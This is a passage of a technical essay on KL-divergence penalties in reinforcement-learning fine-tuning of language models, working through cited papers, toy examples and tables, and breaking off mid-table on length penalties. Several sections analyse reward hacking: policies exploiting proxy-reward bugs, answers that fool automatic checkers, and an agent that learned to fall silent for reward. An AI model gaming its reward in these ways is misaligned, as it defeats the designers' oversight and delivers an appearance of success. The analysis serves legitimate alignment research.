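For the trained model to be right 90% of the time, β should be about 0.15 if the reference is right 1% of the time, 0.23 if it is right 10%, and 0.46 if it is right 50%. The same β therefore has different effects on different models and questions. With β = 0.2, accuracy rises to 60% on a question that the reference gets right 1% of the time, but only to 1.5% on one that it gets right 0.01% of the time.

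### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as an update of beliefs. The reference is the prior, and the evidence is Levine's imaginary observation that the answer is "optimal". If we first subtract the highest reward from every reward, this observation has probability exp(r(x)/β). With β = 1, that is 1 for the good answer and 0.368 for the poor one. Bayes' rule then gives the good answer a posterior probability of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.368) = 0.027, as in the table.

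The Bayesian reading is literally true in one case that Korbak and colleagues describe. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, then π* is exactly the reference model conditioned on writing something inoffensive. With β = 0.1, that probability enters the formula to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had all passed the text. Most rewards are not log-probabilities, so there is no observed evidence to condition on, and the designer decides how much evidence a unit of reward counts as by choosing β. The Bayesian view explains the form of the update, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on such choices.

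The reading does usefully separate choosing a target distribution from getting a model to produce it. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce it, and another is to sample from the reference and reject some of the answers. In the example above, if a program kept every good answer and kept each poor one with probability exp(−1/β), its output would follow π* exactly, without any training. This takes 2.7 samples per answer on average with β = 1, and about 100 with β = 0.1. That is too slow for most products but fast enough to check on a few questions whether a trained model has reached its target.

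### Should a model give only the best answer?

Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They argue that neither better exploration nor a better reward would prevent it. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, people wouldn't want a model that could write only one text.

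This is clearly right for a model that writes stories. Korbak and colleagues concede that one might want only the best translation or summary, but they give two reasons to care about the rest of the distribution. The spread of a model's answers shows how certain it is, and combining several sampled answers often works better than taking the single most probable one. But both reasons are about results. A designer could in principle reward calibrated confidence, or the accuracy of a majority vote, and would then have no further reason to want a spread of answers.

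The argument therefore supports treating the penalty as part of the goal mainly in open-ended tasks, where a designer might well accept a lower average reward to get text that resembles the reference model's. Few designers would accept more wrong answers in mathematics to get that resemblance.

Korbak and colleagues also credit the penalty, rather than reward maximization, with the success of the usual method. They point out that training on reward alone degraded text in many experiments, while methods that only match a target distribution worked about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. The evidence against training on reward alone now looks weaker, because some researchers train models to reason without the penalty, and those models don't degrade. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* offers one explanation, that a model trained on its own samples already tends towards solutions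 close to where it started.

### The penalty preserves proportions, not variety

If the designer wants varied answers, it matters whether π* is varied. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the 2026 ICLR conference, examined this by comparing two answers under the optimal policy. Z cancels, leaving

π*(x₁)/π*(x₂) = [π₀(x₁)/π₀(x₂)] × exp([r(x₁) − r(x₂)]/β).

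When the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, and the two answers keep the ratio they had under the reference. Suppose the reference gives a common correct answer with probability 0.1, a rare correct answer with probability 0.001, and wrong answers the rest of the time:

| β | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer | Wrong answers | Common : rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 100 : 1 |
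| 1 | 23.2% | 0.23% | 76.6% | 100 : 1 |
| 0.5 | 44.9% | 0.45% | 54.6% | 100 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 0.04% | 100 : 1 |

No choice of β raises the probability of the rare answer relative to the common one. Raising β to increase variety mostly produces more wrong answers.

A small β greatly magnifies even slight differences in reward. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher than that of another answer equally likely under the reference becomes e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³, times as likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that every answer with some probability under the reference keeps some probability. The theorem is correct, but it still holds when that remaining probability is only 10⁻⁴³.

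These results narrow the case for including the penalty in the goal. Among equally good answers, the penalty preserves the reference model's proportions exactly. That might suit a designer who wants the model to keep its uncertainty between two diagnoses that earn the same reward. But a designer who wants many different good answers has to rely on the reference model's answers already being varied.

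GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by asking a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, for a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually the 1, which the untrained model already favoured. The formula predicts that the untrained model's ratio of 1s to 2s will survive, so unless that model almost never wrote one of the numbers, the training process must have caused some of the collapse.

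Their remedy is to raise the reward of each good answer y to

r(z) + β[ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y)],

where z is a good answer that the reference finds likely. In the table's last row, this adds 0.1 × ln 100 = 0.46 to the reward of the rare answer, and each correct answer then gets a probability of almost exactly 50%. The addition depends on the answer and the fixed reference but not on the current policy, so a designer can get this kind of variety by combining a KL penalty with an ordinary reward. With the changed reward, many of the runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often.

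A model trained with a version of this method gave an average of 4.6 distinct kinds of answer to creative questions, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard methods. The standard errors were about 0.25, so the result is encouraging but not decisive.

Adding an entropy bonus with weight η also evens out the proportions. GX-Chen and colleagues show that π₀ is raised to the power β/(β + η) in the optimal policy, so when β = η, a ratio of 100 to 1 under π₀ becomes 10 to 1. But the bonus also raises the probability of the very many unlikely wrong answers a language model can give.

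### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π‖π₀), is called the reverse KL and averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL, KL(π₀‖π), averages over the reference model's answers. Textbooks often call the reverse KL mode-seeking, because a distribution fitted with it tends to capture one peak of the target. They call the forward KL mass-covering, because it spreads the fitted distribution over all the peaks.

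GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast comes from fitting distributions that are too simple to match the target, such as a single bell curve for a target with two peaks. A flexible model can match the target exactly in either direction, but changing the direction of the penalty changes the target.

To find the best policy under a forward penalty, consider what a small increase in π(x) gains, which is r(x) + βπ₀(x)/π(x). At the optimum this gain is the same number, Λ, for every answer, since otherwise moving probability from one answer to another would improve the score. Hence

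π(x) = βπ₀(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

with Λ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers again keep their reference ratio, so the forward penalty does nothing for the rare correct answer either. For the earlier choice between a good answer with reference probability 0.01 and a poor one, it gives:

| β | Good answer, reverse penalty | Good answer, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027 | 0.100 |
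| 0.5 | 0.069 | 0.510 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.901 |

The good answer's probability rises sooner under the forward penalty, but at β = 0.1 the poor answer still has a probability of 10%, compared with 0.4% under the reverse penalty.

The directions differ most for behaviour that the reference almost never shows. Suppose a behaviour has a reference probability of one in a billion and gets a reward of 1, while everything else gets 0. With β = 0.1, the best policy under the reverse penalty shows this behaviour in about 2 of every 100,000 answers. The best policy under the forward penalty shows it in 90% of answers, because the forward penalty penalizes a policy only for doing too little of what the reference does. A designer who wants the penalty to keep a model away from unfamiliar behaviour should therefore use the reverse KL.

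Two papers favor different directions of the KL, but they do not test the same change. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the reverse penalty worked better for training a small model on mathematics, and suggests that the forward penalty kept the model more random than was useful. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the reverse KL and approximates the forward KL instead, but it measures the divergence from a target built from the rewards, not from the reference model.

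### When the model can't match its target

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a common drawback of training on such rewards. The model becomes more likely to solve a problem in one attempt, but often less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

This loss must arise because training doesn't reach π*. With rewards of 1 and 0, on every question π* is at least as likely as the reference to be right, so it also does at least as well over many attempts.

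Dymetman proposes an explanation for this. Without a penalty, every policy that is always correct gets the same score, whether it produces one solution or a thousand. Any positive β breaks the tie. As β shrinks towards zero, π* approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the reference with its wrong answers removed and the proportions of its right answers unchanged. But a real model may be unable to represent that distribution. A policy that always writes the same correct answer is much easier to represent, since it only has to make one token likely at each step.

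Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences and about 35% of the reference's output. Each token in the trained model's output depends only on the one before it, so the model can't compare the last token with the first. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous token. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone.

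A model of the same kind can get much closer to the filtered model, but the one that minimizes the forward KL from the filtered model is correct only 39% of the time, barely more often than the reference. Dymetman rates the collapsed model far worse based on its distance from the filtered model, but a designer who needs correct answers would prefer it. When a model can't represent the target, the designer has to decide how much accuracy to give up for variety.

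Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, including Dymetman, explored that choice in a 2026 paper. They trained language models directly towards the filtered model, using a family of divergences ranging from forward to reverse KL. Dymetman reports that divergences closer to forward KL produced more varied answers, and that there was a trade-off between precision and coverage across the family.

Collapse also occurred in the toy experiment when the model could represent the filtered model exactly. When training started from the reference with a small β, the model quickly moved towards producing a single correct sequence. Starting instead from a model already trained with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. This suggests lowering β in stages, although Dymetman did not test that on a full-sized language model.

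### When the reward depends on the model's parameters

So far the question has been which policy is best. Training has to find it by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model's parameters θ raise the objective fastest. For a reward that doesn't depend on θ, the gradient of the expected reward is E[r∇ln π]. It raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. When the reward does depend on θ, the product rule adds a term:

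∇ Σ π(x)r(x) = Σ r(x)∇π(x) + Σ π(x)∇r(x) = E[r∇ln π] + E[∇r].

A KL penalty can be written as a reward of −β ln π(x) + β ln π₀(x) for each answer, and the part with ln π depends on θ. Its contribution to the extra term is β times

E[∇(−ln π)] = −Σ π(x) × ∇π(x)/π(x) = −∇ Σ π(x) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The warehouse robot shows the cancellation. If it goes left with probability 0.8, a small rise in that probability changes −ln π at a rate of −1/0.8 = −1.25 for a left turn and 1/0.2 = 5 for a right turn. The average is 0.8 × (−1.25) + 0.2 × 5 = 0. A program can therefore treat an entropy bonus or a KL penalty as an ordinary number in the reward and still get the right gradient on average.

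The logarithm is special in this respect. For a reward f(π(x)), the extra term is zero under every policy only if π × f′(π) has the same value for all options. With three or more options, only a logarithm has this property, up to constants. For other terms, leaving out E[∇r] can change the strength of the incentive or replace the objective:

| Term in the reward | Incentive with the full gradient | Incentive without E[∇r] |
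|---|---|---|
| −ln π(x) | Be random | The same |
| 1 − π(x) | Be random | The same, at half the strength |
| r(x)/π(x) | None, among policies that try everything | Choose each outcome in proportion to its reward |

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the source of the last row, argues that maximizing expected reward causes the collapse and that a KL penalty only works against it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the probability of that outcome. The expected value of the new reward is Σ π(x) × r(x)/π(x) = Σ r(x), which is the same for every policy that gives each outcome some probability, so the full gradient is zero. Without the extra term, training maximizes Σ r(x) ln π(x) instead, and outcomes worth 1 and 3 end up with probabilities of 25% and 75%, as intended. Omitting the term makes the method work, so someone who read only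 the stated objective would predict the wrong behaviour.

### In the reward or in the loss

A language model can write far too many texts for anyone to compute the KL divergence exactly, so programs estimate it from the model's own samples. With ρ = π₀/π for the sampled token, the two most common estimators are

K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

K1 and K3 both average to the correct KL divergence. For the robot that goes left with probability 0.8, measured against a 50/50 reference, K1 is 0.470 for a left turn and −0.916 for a right turn, while K3 is 0.095 and 0.584. The average is 0.193 in each case. Many programmers prefer K3 because it is never negative and usually varies less.

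A program can subtract either estimate from the reward as a plain number, or add it to the loss, the function that the software differentiates. The correct gradient is generally the sum of two parts, and each placement gives only one of them. Putting the estimate in the reward gives the part that comes from changing which answers the model samples. Putting it in the loss gives the other part, E[∇K], because the software can't differentiate through the sampling. Early work on training from human feedback put K1 in the reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, popularized putting K3 in the loss.

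The robot shows how much the choice matters. The true penalty grows at a rate of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 as the probability of going left rises above 0.8, which pushes the robot back towards 50/50. Each arrangement gives a different average slope:

| Arrangement | Slope at 0.8 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 1.386 | Correct |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | No penalty, only noise |
| K3 in the reward | −0.489 | Pushes away from the reference |
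| K3 in the loss | 1.875 | Acts as a forward KL penalty |
| K3 in both | 1.386 | Correct |

Putting K1 in the loss has no average effect because, as explained above, the extra term vanishes for a logarithm. Putting K3 in the reward pushes the robot away from the reference. With two actions and a 50/50 reference, this happens at every probability other than one half. Logged values of the estimated divergence would look right in all five cases, because both estimators are accurate and any error is in the gradient.

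### Experiments with the four arrangements

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested how these differences affect language models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. The models wrote five answers to each problem, and the reward was an automatic check of the final answer. The researchers then tested the stable versions on two sets of mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology.

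K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse in both models at every β. K1 in the loss made some of the Qwen runs and most of the Llama runs unstable. Shah and colleagues suggest that the noise was to blame, since the term has no average effect. The other two arrangements were stable, and K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the average relative improvements were:

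| Model | Mathematics | College science |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that designers should use the correct gradient by default. Their most convincing evidence is a shorter experiment in which they put K3 in both the reward and the loss. This restored the correct gradient, and the model did better than with K3 in the loss alone, so the estimator did not cause the worse result.

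Part of the advantage of K1 in the reward may come from a weaker penalty. K3 in the loss can pull the policy harder towards the reference at the same β, as it does for the robot, and both stable arrangements gave worse results as β rose. Comparing the arrangements at equal divergence from the reference, instead of equal β, would separate the effect of penalty strength from that of the arrangement itself.

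A better implementation also doesn't show that the penalty was worth having. When the researchers trained another model to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the version with no KL penalty did best. The penalty was more useful when the model learned from answers written by versions of itself from 5 to 20 updates earlier, as large training runs often do to save time. Some of these experiments became unstable without a penalty, but both K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept them stable. In this role the penalty is a training aid, and a designer could test whether removing it at the end of training does any harm.

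None of the four arrangements gives the exact gradient with such old samples, because the answers no longer come from the current policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how to weight the samples to correct for this in each form of the penalty, in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. For fresh samples, a team can check its code before an expensive run by giving it the robot's two-way choice and averaging the gradient over many samples. If the average isn't close to 1.386 at a probability of 0.8, the code is not applying the reverse KL penalty.

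## Does a KL penalty protect against a wrong reward?

A correctly implemented KL penalty keeps a model close to its reference policy. Many designers want this because they don't fully trust the reward. In training from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model is trained to predict which answer they prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that a policy that maximizes the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. This is the oversight reading, since a designer with a perfect reward would not need the safeguard.

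The safeguard works only if the proxy is accurate for answers like the reference's. This is plausible because the human comparisons used to train the proxy are usually between answers from the reference model. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), exploitation gets worse as the policy drifts away from the reward model's training data. The reference must also behave acceptably. Finally, a policy that stays close to the reference must have little to gain from the proxy's errors but something to gain from real improvements.

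### Proxy and true reward at increasing distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how a proxy fails as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained GPT-3 models to maximize a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

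The gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept improving. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The gold score followed

gold score = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to the results for each proxy. It peaks where ln d = a/b − 1. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model.

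Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training sooner would have. It raised the proxy score at any given distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

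If the result holds generally, the penalty helps a designer who knows where to stop, but the designer needs some measurement of the true reward to find that point. A KL divergence that is safe for one method may be wrong for another. Choosing the best of 1,000 samples by proxy score gives a divergence of only 5.9 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), while reinforcement learning reached a much larger divergence for a similar improvement.

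### A rare output with a huge reward

A small divergence can hide a large error. Suppose the reference writes a certain output once in a million times, and a bug in the proxy gives that output a reward of 1,000. Moving 1% of the policy's probability onto it costs

0.01 ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

The average proxy reward rises by 10 while the true reward barely changes, because 99% of the outputs are the same as before. A small KL divergence and a large rise in proxy reward would look like success in a training log.

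The policy would produce the output more than 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, producing it every time would incur a KL penalty of 1.4 (0.1 × 13.8 nats) for a reward of 1,000. Holding the output to 1% would require a β of about 109. Then a reward advantage of 1 would raise an answer's odds by less than 1%, so the model would learn almost nothing useful.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that such gains are possible at any divergence above zero if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. In the table, the policy moves just enough probability onto outputs with a reward of t to raise the average reward by 10. The reference policy produces such outputs with probability 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

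| Reward t | Probability moved | Cost in nats, heavy tail | Cost in nats, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0013 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00002 | 10.0 |

Kwa and colleagues also prove that lowering β raises the true reward without limit if the true reward has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found mostly light tails. Their search for high-scoring text found nothing like the bug above. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have increased the KL divergence by 13.35 nats and the average reward by only about 0.02. However, the search couldn't cover every possible text, and light tails alone don't ensure that a KL penalty protects against a wrong reward. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which shouldn't happen with light-tailed,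 independent errors. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because text that a proxy scores too highly may also have features that people dislike.

Capping the reward removes the heavy tail. If the bug's reward were at most 1, moving 1% of the probability onto it would add at most 0.01 to the expected reward. But a cap can introduce its own errors. For example, Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care about huge losses.

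### Small changes that add up

KL penalties usually compare policies one choice at a time, but small differences can add up over a long run. A robot that goes left 55% of the time instead of 50% has a divergence of 0.005 nats per choice. After 1,000 choices it will have gone left about 550 times. A 50/50 policy would go left at least that often in only about one run in 1,000.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) describe a simulated controller that doses insulin, with a proxy reward that puts too much weight on saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore penalize the divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, which reflect the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there.

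They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 under the new policy, where μ and μ₀ are the new and reference occupancies. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so χ² penalizes large ratios much more heavily. For the one-in-a-million output, χ² is about 100, compared with a KL of 0.08. Their objective is

proxy return − λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1 − r²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference and r is its correlation there with the true reward. They prove that if a policy scores higher on this objective than the reference does, its true return is higher too.

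The buggy output illustrates the theorem. Suppose the rest of the proxy reward is accurate, has a standard deviation of 1, and is unrelated to the bug. The bug adds 1,000² × 0.000001 = 1 to the variance, so σ is 1.41, r is 0.71 and λ is 1. Moving 1% of the probability onto the buggy output raises the proxy reward by 10 but incurs a penalty of √100 = 10, so the policy gains nothing.

Setting λ is difficult because it depends on r. A designer who estimated r from 10,000 of the reference's outputs would have a 99% chance of never seeing the bug. In that case, the designer would conclude that the proxy was perfect and set λ to 0.

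Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in simulations where they knew the true reward. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with each penalty at its best weight. The figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic control | Pandemic response | Glucose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
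| KL between choices | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| KL between occupancies | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| χ² between occupancies | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |

Every penalty prevented the disaster, but in two of the three tasks the ordinary KL penalty allowed almost no improvement on the reference policy. For glucose control, nearly all the benefit came from comparing occupancies rather than from switching to χ². But choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which a designer may not have.

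The two kinds of comparison are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, because the answer is the only thing the policy affects. They differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, so the result matters more as language models take on longer tasks.

### When the reference is itself a prediction

A language model's reference policy is only a prediction of what people would do, though designers often trust it because it imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this makes the KL penalty much weaker. A good predictor gives some probability to things people would never do, because its data can't rule them out. Suppose people never take a certain action, and a very accurate predictor gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. A policy that copies the predictor has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence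 from people, and a faulty reward could make the policy take the action far more often.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor that favours simple explanations. For every hypothesis about how people act, there is an only slightly more complicated one in which they act the same way until some unprecedented event and then start maximizing the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the predictor has to keep giving the second some weight. Once such an event happens, a policy with nearly the highest possible reward can have a small divergence from the predictor. The bound on this divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, but not directly on the amount of human data. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that haven't happened yet, which it does extremely slowly.

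Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. Their agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, Mixtral wrote the student's, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral was also the reference model, and the researchers limited the agent's KL divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after a few silent turns Mixtral gives further silence a higher probability.

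With 10 nats, the agent fell silent less consistently. A policy that always does something the reference does once in 22,000 conversations has a divergence of about 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has such a silent teacher. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated the reference's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

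The experiment doesn't confirm the theorem, since Mixtral isn't an ideal predictor and the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its high reward. But it does show that a strict limit on KL divergence can permit a permanent switch to bad behaviour that adds little divergence. This is a good reason to limit the total divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token, which a one-time switch hardly affects.

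The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If one of those models is correct, staying close to this reference is at least as strict as staying close to the people. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help the rest of the time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model.

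The protection also depends on whose writing the reference model predicts. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model trained to predict text may predict what other AI systems would write, including malign ones. A penalty that keeps a policy close to those predictions would not be a safeguard.

### Dropping the penalty when answers can be checked

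Since 2025, many developers have reduced or removed the penalty when training models to reason about problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 used a β of only 0.001 (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ARMOR*). DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, three successors of GRPO, omit the penalty (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *PrAg-PO*). The developers argue that keeping a model close to the reference may limit its reasoning.

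In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues accept that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve results, but warn that dropping it is risky when the reward comes from a reward model or another language model acting as judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a bad proxy reward without repairing the proxy. The paper recommends correcting the reward instead.

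Dropping the penalty because a program checks the answers fits the oversight reading, since the check does the job that the penalty was there to do. But the check covers only the answer, and it can have bugs. A reward of 1 or 0 rules out heavy tails but not exploits. Suppose the reference writes an output that fools the checker once in a million times:

- If the reference also solves the problem honestly half the time, honest answers remain 500,000 times as common as the exploit under the best policy, whatever β is, because equally rewarded answers keep their proportions.
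- If the reference never solves the problem honestly, the best policy uses the exploit about 2% of the time with β = 0.1 and 99.8% of the time with β = 0.05.

The penalty therefore protects least on problems that are too hard for the model, where β = 0.001 gives almost no protection. Training may also change the proportions on easier problems, since a habit learned on one problem can spread to others.

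*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found that this kind of spread can help or harm. In one setting, training reduced the share of accepted answers that were exploits, and accuracy reached 97.8%. Raising β to 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy to 82.1%. In other settings, exploits took over completely. The paper concludes that the penalty helps only if the reference's mix of honest answers and exploits is better than the mix training would reach without it.

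### Lost abilities and late collapse

Even a correct reward covers only part of what the designer wants. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics and then on general chat, to see how much mathematical ability they kept. In the table, 100 means a model kept all the mathematical ability it had before the chat training, and 0 means it lost as much as a model trained without a penalty.

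| Model size | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68 | 71 | 72 |
| 1.7 billion | 26 | 73 | 75 |
| 4 billion | −340 | 45 | 46 |

CoKL, the paper's own method, applies a forward KL penalty only to the proportions among correct answers, so it doesn't penalize the model for becoming correct more often. Its chat scores matched or slightly exceeded those of training without a penalty. On the largest model, the usual reverse KL penalty preserved abilities less well than no penalty, and its chat score was lower too. The scale exaggerates differences where training without a penalty did little harm, so the score of −340 doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost most of its ability. But the result does show that the usual penalty is not a reliable way to preserve abilities.

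A designer who uses a KL penalty to preserve a model's old abilities treats those abilities as part of the goal. A more direct method is to reward them, for example by keeping some mathematics problems in the training mix and rewarding correct answers. A penalty makes more sense for abilities that the designer can't list or score.

Other experiments tested whether the penalty can prevent the decline that can follow long training. Huang, Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B until its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, was about to fall. They then continued training from that checkpoint, using it as the new reference. Without a penalty, the score fell immediately, although the training reward kept rising. Values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 only delayed the fall. A β of 1 prevented it, but the model also stopped improving.

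Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, saw sudden late collapses in several training methods, with and without a KL penalty. The penalty made little difference to the accuracy of Qwen3-4B:

| Test | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| MATH-500 | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 38.9% | 42.3% |

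For Qwen2.5-7B, the KL penalty lowered the science score from 33.4% to 31.6%. The paper's own method has the model try four ways of solving each problem and penalizes the model if one way grows much faster than the others. This method raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2026 to 56.7%. Its penalty also depends on the policy, but it targets the loss of variety directly.

Lu and colleagues delayed collapse without any KL penalty by varying the instructions and answer formats during training. Instability is therefore a weak reason to restore the penalty unless a team has tried other remedies.

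### When the reference moves

A fixed reference can hold a model back once the model is much better than the reference. Some developers therefore do a reference reset, periodically replacing the reference with the current policy. In the ARMOR experiments, Huang, Wu and colleagues found that penalizing distance from the original base model made performance deteriorate rapidly, so they used the best checkpoint as the reference instead.

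Resetting the reference to the current policy makes the penalty more of a training aid and less of a safeguard, because each reset lets the policy move further from the original reference. In the earlier example, the reference uses the exploit once in a million times on a problem it can't solve honestly. With β = 0.1, the best policy uses the exploit 2% of the time. If that policy becomes the new reference and training continues with the same β, the figure rises to 99.8%. Two rounds with β = 0.1 lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.05, and 100 rounds lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.001.

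Resets can still improve results when the reward is imperfect. Ackermann and colleagues found that resets led to policies for which the reward model was more accurate. They argue that exploits tend to lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the policy loses much of the reward, and that resets lead training towards flatter regions. They therefore also tried penalizing the size of the gradient directly, and report that this worked better than a KL penalty in several kinds of training, including with a language model as judge. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses discrete tokens, and the gradient penalty may not help against an error spread over a broad, flat region.

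A moving reference can still protect against a wrong reward if someone checks each new reference against the true goal before adopting it. Choosing the checkpoint with the best score on held-out problems is a limited version of this check, since it tests only what those problems measure. The designer should also record the policy's divergence from the original model. In the example with two rounds, the final policy is 3.8 nats from its current reference but 13.8 nats from the model the designer originally trusted.

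## Rewarding or penalising an agent's written reasoning

A KL penalty compares a language model's text with what a reference model would have written, regardless of what the text means. Other terms score the content or length of the model's written reasoning. People often group these terms together as "grading the chain of thought", although designers add them for different purposes. A length penalty is meant to limit computation, a step-level reward to encourage correct steps on the way to an answer, and a penalty on stated intentions to change what the model is inclined to do. The three tests give a different result for each term, even though these terms usually depend only on text the model produces and so count as outcome-only rewards.

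### Charging for length

A simple length penalty sets

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (number of tokens).

With a penalty of λ per token, writing another n tokens of reasoning increases the expected reward only if it raises the probability of a correct answer by more than λn. If λ = 0.005, for example, 100 more tokens have to raise that probability by more than 50 percentage points.

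*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) used this formula, with λ = 0.005, to train a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The table gives the model's results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The last column is calculated from the averages using the formula, without the small KL penalty that was also in the objective.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Average tokens | Accuracy − 0.005 × tokens |
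|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
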